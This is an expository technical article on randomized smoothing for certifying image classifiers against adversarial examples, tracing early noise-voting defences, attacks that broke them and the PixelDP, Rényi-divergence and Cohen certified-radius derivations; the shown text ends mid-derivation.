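# Randomized smoothing: certifying classifiers against adversarial examples by Monte Carlo sampling

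## What a robustness certificate promises

Randomized smoothing makes a classifier provably resistant to small changes in its input. A classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that assigns an input such as a photograph to one of a fixed set of classes. The method adds random noise to each of many copies of the input, runs the classifier on them and returns the most common class. It then computes a distance from the share of copies assigned to that class, and no change to the input shorter than that distance alters the result. Most of the research concerns images, because image classifiers turned out to fail badly on deliberately altered pictures.

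### Adversarial examples and the size of a change

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) describes the best-known failure. GoogLeNet, a network trained on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs, classed a photograph of a panda as a panda with 57.7% confidence. For each number in the image, the researchers then computed whether raising or lowering it would increase the network's error, and they moved every number one step in that direction. The step was 1/255 of the range from black to white, the smallest that an 8-bit image can record. The altered picture looks the same to a person, but GoogLeNet classed it as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

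An adversarial example is an image with a small, carefully chosen change that makes the classifier return a wrong class. Goodfellow and colleagues explain the effect as many small changes adding up. Suppose a unit in the network computes a weighted sum of n inputs, with weights of average size m. If an attacker moves every input by s in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum moves by s × m × n. With many thousands of inputs, that shift is large even though each input moves by only s.

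Random noise of the same size as an adversarial perturbation does much less harm, since the effects of its changes to individual pixels mostly cancel. For the same reason, training on random noise does little to protect a network. In "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples", a network trained on handwritten digits with random noise on every pixel still misclassified 86.2% or 90.4% of adversarial examples, depending on the kind of noise, compared with 89.4% without noise. Randomized smoothing also trains on noisy images, usually with much stronger noise, but its guarantee comes from the vote over noisy copies at prediction time.

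Any claim about "small" changes needs a measure of size. The most important one here is the ℓ2 norm, or ordinary Euclidean length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each number in the image. Pixel values conventionally run from 0 to 1. On ImageNet, a change of ℓ2 norm 1.0 could alter one pixel by the full 255 steps, ten pixels by 80 steps, 100 pixels by 25, or 1,000 pixels by 8 (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019, *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*).

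Much of the literature on attacks instead uses the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single number. A change that is small in ℓ∞ norm can be much larger in ℓ2 norm. The panda picture changed by 1/255 in ℓ∞ norm, but a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels holds 150,528 numbers, and changing each by 1/255 gives an ℓ2 norm of about 1.5. A guarantee that covers ℓ2 changes up to 0.5 would therefore not cover the change to the panda picture.

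### Surviving attacks and having a proof

One way to defend a classifier is to change it until the known attacks stop working. This kind of defence is empirical because the evidence for it is that people attacked it and failed. The most successful is adversarial training, in which the developer generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the network to classify them correctly. This helps, but the failure of one attack doesn't show that a better one would also fail.

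In practice, later attacks often broke defences that had withstood earlier ones. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted that year. All nine were meant to withstand an attacker with full knowledge of the network, but none came with a proof. Seven worked mainly by making the gradient useless. The gradient shows which direction increases the error, and the standard attacks follow it. The researchers got around six of these seven defences completely and one partly. Used on their own, four of the seven ended at 0% accuracy under attack. Adversarial training held up, and a network trained this way for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes, kept 47% accuracy under attack with an ℓ∞ bound of 0.031.

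Some of the broken defences transformed the input at random before classifying it, so an attacker who computed the gradient from a single random draw got a misleading direction. Athalye and colleagues defeated them by averaging the gradient over many draws. A method built on noise therefore needs some argument for its robustness beyond the randomness itself.

Defences against adversarial examples have a poor record because an attacker has to find only one way in, while a defender has to show that there is none. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that later analysis had shown over thirty peer-reviewed defences to be ineffective.

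A certified defence comes with a proof. For a given input, one can obtain a guarantee that the prediction stays constant within some set around it, often a ball of fixed radius in the ℓ2 or ℓ∞ norm. The guarantee covers every change inside the ball, including those from attacks that nobody has invented. Silva and Najafirad (2020), in *Opportunities and Challenges in Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness*, put the contrast in terms of the worst-case loss, the largest error that any permitted change can cause:

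max L(f(x + δ), y), over all changes δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ r

where x is the input, y its true class, f the classifier, L the loss function that measures its error and r the permitted size. An attack finds some particular δ, so it yields a lower bound on this maximum, and the truth may be worse. Certification needs an upper bound.

A certificate guarantees that the prediction stays the same throughout the chosen ball, not that it is correct. If a classifier labels a panda as a gibbon, a certificate can guarantee that it makes the same mistake on every nearby image. The guarantee does not cover changes outside the ball, even those that leave the image's content intact. For example, shifting a detailed photograph sideways by a few pixels changes many pixel values, so the change usually has a large ℓ2 norm. A small certified radius is not evidence that an adversarial example lies just beyond it.

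### Why verification had not reached ImageNet by 2019

The most direct way to obtain a certificate is to analyse the network itself. A trained network performs fixed arithmetic, so a solver can in principle determine whether any change of a given size alters the output. The activation functions make this difficult. The most common is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. If we fix which case applies at every ReLU, the network becomes a linear function and the question is easy to answer, but n ReLUs allow up to 2ⁿ combinations.

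*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so every known algorithm's running time grows exponentially on the hardest instances. Its solver delays splitting each ReLU into its two cases for as long as possible, and often avoids the split entirely. This made it practical to verify 45 prototype networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, each with 300 ReLUs. The solver still takes exponential time in the worst case, as the textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) notes.

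Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, got much further because the permitted changes are small. Within a small region around an image, many ReLUs provably stay in one case, so the solver need not consider the other. They handled networks with over 100,000 ReLUs. For one classifier of handwritten digits, they determined for every test image whether changes of up to 0.1 per pixel could produce an adversarial example, and found that they could for 4.38% of the images. All their experiments used handwritten digits or CIFAR-10, and Cohen and colleagues add that exact methods worked on networks of this size only when training had limited what the networks could express.

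The alternative is an approximate answer that errs on the safe side. A relaxation-based method encloses the set of outputs that a perturbed input can reach in a larger, simpler set. If no output in the larger set has a different class, the certificate is valid. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, and the input may still be robust. This takes far less computation than exact verification, but loose bounds at one layer produce looser bounds at the next, and after many layers the enclosing set may be too large to prove anything. Developers can train a network so that its bounds stay tight, but this severely restricts the network. Cohen and colleagues cite one such method, whose designers reported that many of their networks' weights had become exactly zero.

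Other researchers bounded how fast a network's output can change with its input (the Lipschitz constant), but these bounds were very loose for expressive networks. According to Cohen and colleagues, as of 2019 nobody had made any of these approaches work on a network large enough for ImageNet at full resolution. Many also depended on a specific architecture.

### The smoothed classifier

Randomized smoothing leaves the network unverified. It builds a second classifier out of the first and certifies that one instead. The ordinary network is the base classifier, f. The smoothed classifier, g, returns the class that f is most likely to give when one adds Gaussian noise to the input:

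g(x) = the class c that maximises P(f(x + ε) = c), where ε is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every coordinate

The developer chooses the noise level σ, which is the same for all inputs. On the 0-to-1 pixel scale, σ = 0.5 makes a picture visibly grainy. The top-class probability, p_A, is the probability that f returns its most frequent class on a noisy copy of x. The certified radius, R, is an ℓ2 distance from x within which the prediction of g provably does not change. R grows with p_A and σ, by a formula that researchers improved between 2018 and 2019.

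The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier g, not to the base classifier f, which may have adversarial examples all around x. Computing p_A exactly is not possible for a neural network, so it is estimated by sampling. The certificate therefore holds with high probability, typically at least 99.9%, whereas an exact verifier would give certainty.

### Gaussian noise, and a picture in the plane

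Gaussian noise changes each number in an image by a separate random draw from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If the image has d numbers, the total length of the noise is nearly always close to σ√d. For a 224 × 224 colour image and σ = 0.5, that is about 194, far larger than an adversarial change of length 1. This gives some support to Cohen and colleagues' interpretation that the large random changes "drown out" the small adversarial one, but comparing total lengths exaggerates the advantage. Along any single direction, the noise follows a one-dimensional bell curve with standard deviation σ, however large d is. In the direction of the attack, the noise typically moves the image by about 0.5, while the attack moves it by 1, or two standard deviations.

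The total length of the noise also matters because it puts almost every noisy copy far from the clean image. Training only on clean images would not prepare a network to classify these copies, so developers train the base classifier on noisy images too.

Turning vote shares into distances takes one standard function. Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 that lies below z. Its inverse, Φ⁻¹, starts from the share and returns the point. Three values are worth keeping in mind:

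| Share p | Φ⁻¹(p) |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 1.28 |
| 0.99 | 2.33 |

Raising the share from 90% to 99% adds nearly as much to the value as raising it from 50% to 90%. The value grows without limit as the share approaches 100%, but slowly.

Suppose the inputs are points in a plane, and f labels everything to the left of a vertical line blue and everything to the right red. Suppose also that x is on the blue side, 0.64 from the line, and σ = 0.5. The noisy copies form a round cloud centred on x, and p_A is the fraction of the cloud to the left of the line. Only the horizontal component of the noise matters. The line is 0.64/0.5 = 1.28 standard deviations away, so p_A = Φ(1.28), or 90%. If an attacker moves x halfway to the line, the blue fraction falls to Φ(0.64), about 74%, and g still returns blue. The vote is tied when x is on the line, and g returns red once x is past it.

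Someone who cannot see the line can also work backwards to its distance. If they know that the line is straight and that 90% of the cloud is blue, the distance is σ × Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. They need to know the noise level σ, because at the same distance the blue share would be 99.5% with σ = 0.25 and 74% with σ = 1.

When the boundary is straight, f and g agree everywhere, so smoothing gains nothing. Now suppose f also has a small red island inside the blue region, a disc of radius 0.1 whose centre is 0.3 from x and as far from the line as x is. Then f has an adversarial example only 0.2 from x. The island hardly affects g, because fewer than 2% of the noisy copies of x land in it. Even at the centre of the island, where f returns red, f classifies about 88% of the noisy copies as blue, so g returns blue.

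In a real network, the boundaries between regions are not straight and cannot be seen, and the input space has 150,528 dimensions instead of the plane's two. Sampling gives only the vote share. The mathematical problem behind the method is to find how large a radius the vote share alone can justify, whatever the shape of the regions.

### Measures over a test set

A certificate applies to one input. To compare classifiers, researchers use certified accuracy at radius r, the share of test inputs that g classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least r. Suppose a test set has five images. The classifier is right on three of them, with certified radii of 0.2, 0.6 and 1.1. It is wrong on the fourth, with a certified radius of 0.9, and on the fifth the vote is too close for any certificate. The fourth image doesn't count at any radius because its prediction is wrong. Certified accuracy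 is therefore 60% at radius 0, 40% at radius 0.5 and 20% at radius 1.0.

Many papers summarize the curve with the average certified radius (ACR), the mean radius over the test set with misclassified inputs counted as zero. The image without a certificate in the example also counts as zero, so the ACR is (0.2 + 0.6 + 1.1)/5 = 0.38. This equals the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius. One very large radius can raise the ACR as much as several modest ones, and from 2024 on researchers disputed whether the ACR measures robustness at all.

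## 2017 to 2018: voting over noisy copies without a guarantee

Researchers used voting over noisy copies as a defence before anyone had proved that it worked. Two such methods appeared in 2017, both supported by experimental evidence. Region-based classification samples around the image and leaves the network unchanged, while Random Self-Ensemble builds the noise into the network.

### Region-based classification

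Cao and Gong (2017), in *Mitigating Evasion Attacks to Deep Neural Networks via Region-based Classification*, began by attacking a network that recognises the handwritten digits of the MNIST collection. They picked one test image of a zero at random and applied the three Carlini-Wagner attacks, which they regarded as the strongest available. These attacks search for the smallest change to an image that makes a network return a wrong class. One measures the change by its ℓ2 norm, one by its ℓ∞ norm and one by the number of pixels altered. Targeting each of the other nine digits with each attack gave 27 adversarial examples.

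Cao and Gong drew 10,000 random points from a hypercube around the original image and around each adversarial example, moving every pixel by a random amount of at most 0.3 on the 0-to-1 scale. The network classed almost all the points around the original image as zeros. It did the same for most of the points around most of the adversarial examples, although it misclassified the examples themselves. Cao and Gong concluded that adversarial examples lie close to the boundary of the correct class. This is plausible for attacks that minimize the change to the image, since they stop once they cross the boundary.

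The defence classifies an image by drawing 1,000 points from the hypercube around it, running the network on each and returning the most common class. This is the smoothed classifier g with uniform noise instead of Gaussian noise. It works with any existing network without retraining.

Cao and Gong chose the size of the hypercube using only unaltered images, because a defender may not know which adversarial examples to expect. They raised the largest permitted pixel change, r, in steps of 0.01 until the vote became less accurate than the network alone on 5,000 validation images, and kept the last value before that. This gave r = 0.3 for MNIST and r = 0.02 for CIFAR-10. On test images, the vote with these values matched the network's accuracy of 99.4% on MNIST and 90.1% on CIFAR-10. A network with a simple form of adversarial training reached only 88.1% on CIFAR-10.

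A majority vote has no useful gradient, because a tiny change to the image usually leaves every vote as it was. Cao and Gong therefore computed the attacks on the base classifier and tried the resulting images on the vote. All of these attacks succeeded every time against the base classifier. Against the vote, they succeeded at the following rates on 100 test images from each collection:

| Size measured by | MNIST, chosen wrong class | MNIST, any wrong class | CIFAR-10, chosen wrong class | CIFAR-10, any wrong class |
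|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 norm | 0.2% | 19% | 2.6% | 16% |
| ℓ∞ norm | 0.1% | 12% | 2.7% | 17% |
| Pixels altered | 19.1% | 95% | 6.3% | 41% |

The columns for any wrong class matter more for security, since any mistake is often enough for an attacker. Even so, most of the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks failed.

Other results in the same paper are less favourable. The ℓ2 attack has a confidence setting, which requires the wrong class to lead by a margin and so pushes the image deeper into the wrong region. When the attacker tried many settings, together with one other ℓ2 attack, and kept the smallest change that produced any wrong class, the success rate was 100% on both collections. The vote raised the average ℓ2 norm of the successful changes by only 17% on MNIST, from 1.35 for the unprotected network to 1.58, and by about 70% on CIFAR-10, from 0.11 to 0.19.

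Cao and Gong also designed an attack on their own defence. It takes an adversarial example for the base classifier and enlarges the change to the image in the same direction, moving it further from the boundary. Its highest success rates at producing the chosen wrong class were 64% on MNIST, with the change doubled, and 85% on CIFAR-10, with the change multiplied by 2.8. These rates overstate the attack's success, because some of the altered MNIST digits were no longer recognisable to a person. Cao and Gong's stated aim was to make attacks harder without losing accuracy on ordinary images, and they did not claim to eliminate adversarial examples. They left adversarial examples that withstand random noise to future work.

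### Random Self-Ensemble

In *Towards Robust Neural Networks via Random Self-ensemble*, Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2017) inserted a noise layer before every convolution layer (a layer that applies the same small filters across the whole image). Each noise layer adds fresh Gaussian noise to its input. The first acts on the image itself and the others on intermediate results inside the network. In the main CIFAR-10 experiment, σ was 0.2 for the first noise layer and 0.1 for the rest.

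The algorithm also uses noise during training. At each step it draws new noise for every layer, computes the loss of the noisy network and adjusts the weights. To classify an image, it runs the network several times with new noise each time, adds up the probabilities for each class and returns the class with the highest total. The researchers used 50 runs in their comparisons, though accuracy hardly improved beyond about ten.

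Random Self-Ensemble is named after the ensemble, a group of networks whose outputs are combined. Ensembles are often more robust than single networks but take more memory. The paper's example is AlexNet, an early image classifier, which needs 240 MB for one copy and 24 GB for a hundred. In Random Self-Ensemble, each draw of the noise defines a slightly different network with the same weights. The exact average over the noise therefore covers infinitely many networks, while the developer stores only one set of weights. However, each prediction samples just 10 or 50 of these networks, and each sample requires a full run. Because the networks share all their weights, they probably have more mistakes in common than the separately trained networks that later researchers combined with smoothing.

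Liu, Cheng and colleagues gave two theoretical reasons for the design. The first explains why training with noise should make the averaged prediction accurate. Let p_ε(y) be the probability that the network assigns to the correct class y under noise ε. Training minimises the average of the individual losses, while the quality of the ensemble depends on the loss of the average. For the usual logarithmic loss, Jensen's inequality gives

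average of −log p_ε(y) ≥ −log (average of p_ε(y))

For example, if two noise draws assign the correct class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, the average loss is 0.40, while the loss of the averaged probability, 0.7, is 0.36. Training lowers the average loss, which is an upper bound on the ensemble's loss. This argument concerns accuracy on ordinary inputs and does not depend on there being an attacker.

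The second reason concerns robustness. If the noise is small, one can expand the loss L around zero noise. The first-order term averages out, because the noise is as likely to point one way as the other, and this leaves

average of L(ε) ≈ L(0) + (σ²/2) × tr(H)

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the noise, and tr(H) is the sum of its diagonal entries. Training with noise thus resembles ordinary training plus a penalty on the curvature of the loss. Liu, Cheng and colleagues identify this penalty with the Lipschitz constant of the loss and conclude that noisy training is equivalent to keeping that constant small.

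The penalty probably helps, since it discourages sharp bends in the loss near the training images. But the equivalence doesn't follow, because curvature is the rate at which the slope changes, while the Lipschitz constant bounds the slope itself. A loss that rises steeply in a straight line has no curvature. The derivation also assumes that the loss is convex, which is not generally true of neural networks, and that σ is very small, though the experiments used 0.2 on images scaled from 0 to 1. Even a correct derivation would describe a tendency during training and would not limit what an attacker can do to a new image.

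The experiments were stronger. Liu, Cheng and colleagues attacked several defended networks with the ℓ2 version of the Carlini-Wagner attack, aiming for any wrong class. The attack balances two goals, a wrong prediction and a small change, and a parameter c sets the weight on the first. As c grows, the attacker accepts larger changes. The following accuracies are for VGG16, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10:

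| c | No defence | Best earlier defence tested | Random Self-Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 30.4% | 75.1% | 90.0% |
| 0.03 | 8.9% | 47.9% | 86.1% |
| 0.1 | 3.6% | 20.7% | 67.2% |
| 0.2 | 2.2% | 13.5% | 34.8% |

The undefended network is 92% accurate when nobody attacks it. The earlier defence in the table trains on images with Gaussian noise (σ = 0.05) and uses a modified ReLU, but adds no noise at prediction time. A stronger form of adversarial training, which attacks the network with many gradient steps at each stage of training, did slightly better than Random Self-Ensemble but took about ten times as long to train.

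Averaging over 50 runs gave about eight percentage points more accuracy than a single run for c below 0.4. Under much stronger attacks, with an average ℓ2 change above 0.93, averaging made the result worse. The researchers suspect that most of the noisy networks are wrong at that strength, which makes the average wrong too, while a single run is sometimes right by luck.

### How the two designs differ

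| | Region-based classification | Random Self-Ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Where the noise enters | Image only | Image and intermediate results |
| Distribution | Uniform in a hypercube | Gaussian |
| Noise on CIFAR-10 images | At most 0.02 per pixel value | σ = 0.2 |
| What one combines | Predicted classes | Class probabilities |
| Runs per prediction | 1,000 | 50, or about 10 in practice |
| Network retrained | No | Yes, with noise |

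Retraining largely accounts for the difference in noise. A uniform distribution between −0.02 and 0.02 has a standard deviation of about 0.012, so Random Self-Ensemble added roughly 17 times as much noise to a CIFAR-10 image. When Liu, Cheng and colleagues added their noise layers to an ordinary trained network only at prediction time, accuracy fell to about 20% even without an attack. Cao and Gong's rule for choosing r avoids this loss by keeping the noise small, which also limits the vote to points close to the image.

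Averaging the probabilities from the runs gives an attacker a gradient to follow, because the average changes smoothly with the image. A hard vote has no such gradient, but it gives less protection than it seems to, because the attacker knows the underlying network and can use its gradients instead. Later randomized smoothing combines features of the two designs. Like region-based classification, it adds noise only to the image and counts predicted classes, and like Random Self-Ensemble, it uses Gaussian noise and a network trained with noise.

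### Attacks designed for the vote

Cao and Gong's own attack kept to the direction that the attack on the base classifier had found. A better attack would search directly for an image whose noisy copies the network also misclassifies. He, Li and Song (2018), in *Decision Boundary Analysis of Adversarial Examples*, built one, called OptMargin. It replaces the vote with 20 copies of the image, of which 19 have fixed shifts in random directions at right angles to each other and one has no shift. It then minimises

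‖x′ − x‖² + c × (ℓ₁(x′) + … + ℓ₂₀(x′))

where x is the original image, x′ the altered one, ‖x′ − x‖ the ℓ2 norm of the change, and ℓᵢ a loss that is positive as long as the network classifies copy i correctly and zero once it doesn't. The attacker thus looks for the smallest change that fools all 20 copies at once.

He and colleagues tested OptMargin on 100 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, against a vote with Cao and Gong's values of r and 100 samples. The vote was 95% accurate on MNIST and 71% on CIFAR-10 against the ordinary low-confidence Carlini-Wagner attack, but only 1% and 5% accurate against OptMargin. With an adversarially trained network, the vote's accuracy was 10% and 5%. In a more preliminary test on ImageNet, its accuracy fell from 66% on unaltered images to 16%.

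OptMargin has no fixed limit on the size of the change, and any defence fails if the attacker may change the image enough, so the sizes are as important as the accuracies. On the normally trained networks, OptMargin's changes were on average about twice as large as those of the low-confidence attack on MNIST and 37% larger on CIFAR-10. People could see the changes to the MNIST digits but could still recognise them as the same digits. Cao and Gong had suggested that adversarial examples able to defeat the vote would be distorted enough to detect by other means. They had a high-confidence attack in mind, but OptMargin needed 26% less change than that attack on MNIST and 60% less on CIFAR-10.

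He and colleagues also explained why voting had seemed to work so well. They moved from each image in about a thousand random directions and recorded the distance to the nearest boundary and the class behind it. Low-confidence adversarial examples were close to the boundary in most directions, and the class behind it was usually the correct one, so a small random step in almost any direction restored the right answer. This supports Cao and Gong's observation, which rested on a single digit, but the observation applies only to examples from particular attacks. OptMargin's examples lay further from the boundary in many directions, and the hypercube around them often contained mostly the wrong class.

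A second network, which He and colleagues trained on the boundary distances, could still tell these examples from ordinary images with 90.4% accuracy on MNIST. But nobody had yet designed an attack to fool this detector, and the researchers left open whether such an attack could succeed. Their experiments tested few attacks and used small samples, but these limits hardly weaken the case against voting.

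The gradient averaging with which Athalye and colleagues broke other randomised defences rests on an identity. If t(x) is a randomly transformed copy of the image and f is a differentiable output of the network, such as a class probability, then

gradient of the average of f(t(x)) = average of the gradients of f(t(x))

The mean gradient over many noisy copies therefore estimates the gradient the attacker needs, but it takes more computation. This applies directly to Random Self-Ensemble, because its prediction is an average of differentiable outputs.

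Liu, Cheng and colleagues anticipated some of this. In their revised evaluation, they assumed that the attacker knew about the randomisation, and they changed the attack's objective to account for it, so their high accuracies don't come from an attack that ignored the noise. Two of them returned to the question in *Adv-BNN* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2018), where the attack tries to maximise the expected loss over the randomness by drawing new noise at every gradient step. The paper describes Random Self-Ensemble as about as robust as strong adversarial training. Its new method, which makes the network's weights random and trains them on adversarial examples, was 14 percentage points more accurate than either on CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.035. This is some independent support for combining noise with training, although the two papers share authors and neither rules out a better attack.

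The 2017 version of *Random Self-Ensemble* overstated its protection against attackers who cannot see inside the network. Such an attacker can estimate the network's gradient by changing one pixel slightly and comparing the outputs. The paper argued that the defence would "perfectly prevent" this type of attack, because the two outputs would come from different draws of the noise. But the attacker can repeat each query and average the answers to reduce the error from the noise, so the attack is still possible but takes more queries. *Adv-BNN* describes the benefit as this increase in queries.

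Checks of this kind later became standard. *Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape* (2022) describes them as a requirement for research on randomised defences, whose designers must show that their results do not depend on hiding the gradient. Many researchers had come to treat the absence of five known warning signs as sufficient evidence that a defence was not hiding its gradient. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) argues that these signs do not cover every way a defence can do so.

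### The missing radius

Neither defence guaranteed a distance within which its prediction could not change. Cao and Gong's method counts 1,000 votes, returns the winner and discards the count, so a result of 990 to 10 and one of 501 to 499 produce the same output. The 990 to 10 result seems much safer, but calculating a guaranteed distance from it requires knowing how the votes around the original image limit the votes around an altered one.

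This link is weak for a hypercube. Suppose an attacker changes each of the 784 pixels of an MNIST image by 0.05, for an ℓ2 norm of 1.4, about the size of the Carlini-Wagner changes above. With r = 0.3, each pixel's random value comes from a range 0.6 wide, and the old and new ranges overlap by 92% (ignoring the limits at black and white). But a point lies in both hypercubes only if all 784 of its values fall in the overlap, and 0.92 to the power of 784 is practically zero, so the two votes use almost entirely different points. Unless we know something about the shape of the boundary, we can infer almost nothing about the vote around the altered image, even from a unanimous vote around the original.

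Gaussian noise is better suited to ℓ2 changes because the overlap between two Gaussian clouds depends only on the distance between their centres divided by σ, not on the number of pixels. Random Self-Ensemble already added such noise to the image in its first layer, but it did not use this property to derive a radius. Other researchers first did so in 2018.

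## 2018 to 2019: from a loose radius to a tight one

Between February 2018 and February 2019, three groups each derived a certified radius from the classes that f returns on noisy copies of the input, and each radius was larger than the one before. All three radii depend on the noise level σ, the top-class probability p_A, and the probability p_B that f returns its second most frequent class (the runner-up). The theory is easier to follow if we treat both probabilities as known rather than estimated from samples.

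The same example works for all three methods. Suppose σ = 0.5, and f returns the top class on 90% of the noisy copies, the runner-up on 5%, and other classes on the remaining 5%.

### PixelDP: a guarantee from differential privacy

The first guarantee came from the theory of data privacy. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018) noticed that a privacy guarantee for a database and a robustness guarantee for a classifier require nearly the same thing. They called their defence PixelDP.

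Differential privacy is a property of a randomised computation on a database. A hospital, for example, may want to publish statistics without revealing whether a particular patient has a disease. It can add random noise to the results, so that any published figure would have been almost as likely if that patient's record had been different. Formally, a randomised algorithm M is (β, γ)-differentially private if, for any two databases D and D′ at a distance of at most 1 and any set S of possible outputs,

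P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^β × P(M(D′) ∈ S) + γ

The distance between two databases is usually the number of records that differ. When β and γ are small, the two databases produce nearly the same distribution of outputs. Privacy researchers write ε and δ for β and γ, but here ε is the noise and δ is the attacker's change to the image.

Lecuyer and colleagues treated the image as the database and each of its coordinates as a record, and measured the distance between two images by the ℓ2 norm of their difference. If a randomised classifier is differentially private in this sense, a small change to the image cannot alter the classifier's output distribution much. Differential privacy in machine learning usually hides the training examples, but PixelDP applies the inequality to the image being classified, for robustness rather than privacy.

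Two known facts make this usable. The first is a rule for Gaussian noise. Adding noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate satisfies the definition for all changes of length up to L if

σ = L × √(2 ln(1.25/γ)) / β, where β must not exceed 1

The inequality also holds for anything computed from the noisy image alone. That includes the class the network returns, whatever the network's architecture or size, because the noisy image is its only input. Certification therefore doesn't require analysing the network, the step that had kept verification methods from being used on ImageNet.

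The condition for robustness takes a few lines. Let p_A′ and p_B′ be the probabilities of the same two classes after the attacker has changed the image. For the top class, the inequality gives p_A ≤ e^β p_A′ + γ. For the runner-up, we apply it in the opposite direction, from the altered image to the original. Together,

p_A′ ≥ (p_A − γ)/e^β and p_B′ ≤ e^β p_B + γ

The top class stays ahead if its lower limit exceeds the runner-up's upper limit, which rearranges to

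p_A > e^(2β) p_B + (1 + e^β) γ

The same condition covers every other class, because none of them has a probability above p_B. Once p_A and p_B are known, the certificate holds with certainty even when γ is positive, because γ only loosens the limits. In privacy applications, people often read γ as the chance that the protection fails.

To turn the condition into a distance, one solves the noise rule for γ, inserts the result and solves for L. An appendix by Cohen and colleagues gives the radius in the notation of later work:

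R = the maximum over β of σβ / √(2 ln(1.25(1 + e^β) / (p_A − e^(2β) p_B)))

where β lies between 0 and 1 and is small enough to keep p_A − e^(2β) p_B positive. In the example, the best choice is β = 1, which gives R = 0.24. At that distance γ is 0.143, and the two limits meet at 28%. The bound thus allows for the possibility that a change of length 0.24 lowers the top class from 90% to 28% and raises the runner-up from 5% to 28%.

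The limit on β also means that the formula would give a radius of only 0.57σ even if f returned the same class on every noisy copy.

PixelDP produced the first certificates for an ImageNet-scale network. Lecuyer and colleagues averaged the network's output scores instead of counting classes. The argument still holds, because the inequality applies to the average of any output between 0 and 1. They also allowed the noise to be added after the first layers, provided that the developer limits how much those layers can amplify a change to the image. For ImageNet, they placed a small autoencoder (a network trained to reproduce its input) in front of an existing classifier, Inception-v3, and added the noise inside the autoencoder, so they didn't have to retrain the whole classifier.

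The certified accuracy at radius 0.1 was 60% on both ImageNet and CIFAR-10. Accuracy on unaltered images fell from 77.5% to 69.0% on ImageNet and from 95.5% to 86.3% on CIFAR-10. A change of length 0.1 can alter a single pixel value by only 25 of its 255 steps, so the guarantee was weak, but no earlier certified defence had given any guarantee for networks this large. The certificate's soundness depends only on the noise at prediction time, but certified accuracy was close to zero when the researchers trained without noise.

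### A larger radius from Rényi divergence

Li, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise*, kept the plan of comparing the noisy copies of two nearby images, but they measured the difference in another way. The Rényi divergence of a distribution Q from a distribution P is

D(Q‖P) = (1/(λ − 1)) × ln(average over P of (Q/P)^λ)

where Q/P is the ratio of the two probabilities or densities, and the order λ is any number above 1. The divergence is zero if the distributions are identical and grows as they separate. For two Gaussian clouds with the same σ whose centres are ‖δ‖ apart, it is exactly λ‖δ‖²/(2σ²). No approximate rule with a constant such as 1.25 is needed.

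Running a classifier on the noisy images cannot increase the divergence, for much the same reason that later computation preserves differential privacy. The divergence between the class probabilities before and after the attack is therefore at most λ‖δ‖²/(2σ²). The remaining step is to find how large this divergence must be before another class can win.

Li and colleagues solved this as a minimisation problem. Of all the ways to redistribute the probabilities so that the top class no longer leads, which one has the smallest divergence from the original? The answer is a tie between the top class and the runner-up, with the other classes kept in their original proportions. Its divergence is

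−ln(1 − p_A − p_B + 2m), with m = ((p_A^(1−λ) + p_B^(1−λ))/2)^(1/(1−λ))

The quantity m is a kind of average of p_A and p_B that leans towards the smaller one. If the two Gaussian clouds are closer together than this, no tie is possible. Setting the two expressions equal and solving for ‖δ‖ gives

R = the maximum over λ > 1 of σ × √(−(2/λ) × ln(1 − p_A − p_B + 2m))

Cohen and colleagues restate this radius beside PixelDP's but misprint the outer exponent of m as 1 − λ instead of 1/(1 − λ).

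In the example, the best order is about 1.37. In the nearest tie, the top class and the runner-up have 42.7% each and the other classes share 14.6%. Its divergence from the original probabilities is 1.07. Two clouds with σ = 0.5 have that divergence when their centres are 0.62 apart, so the radius is 0.62, more than two and a half times the PixelDP value. When Li and colleagues compared the two formulas over many values of p_A and p_B, theirs always gave a larger radius, and it was more than twice as large when the two probabilities were far apart.

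They also trained the network with a penalty for giving different outputs on clean and noisy copies of an image. On CIFAR-10, they certified 65.6% of test images at a radius of 36/255 (about 0.14), with 80.5% accuracy on unaltered images. The best relaxation-based method in their comparison certified 58.7%, with 68.8% accuracy. On MNIST, at a radius of 1.58, the relaxation-based method certified more images than smoothing (74.6% against 69.0%) but was less accurate on unaltered digits (81.4% against 98.9%). These results made smoothing competitive with methods that analyse the network, at least on small images.

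Li and colleagues noticed that their classifiers resisted actual attacks at distances well beyond the certified radius. They suggested that the bound might be loose or that someone might still invent a stronger attack. Within months, a better bound showed that the first explanation was at least partly right.

### The tight radius

Cohen and colleagues dropped both privacy and divergences and asked directly how many noisy copies could change class. They also gave the method its present name, because "PixelDP" refers to differential privacy, which their analysis no longer used. Their Theorem 1 states that g returns the top class for every change of ℓ2 norm less than

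R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

The theorem holds for any base classifier f, even a randomized one. It also holds with a lower bound in place of p_A and an upper bound in place of p_B, which matters because sampling can provide only such bounds.

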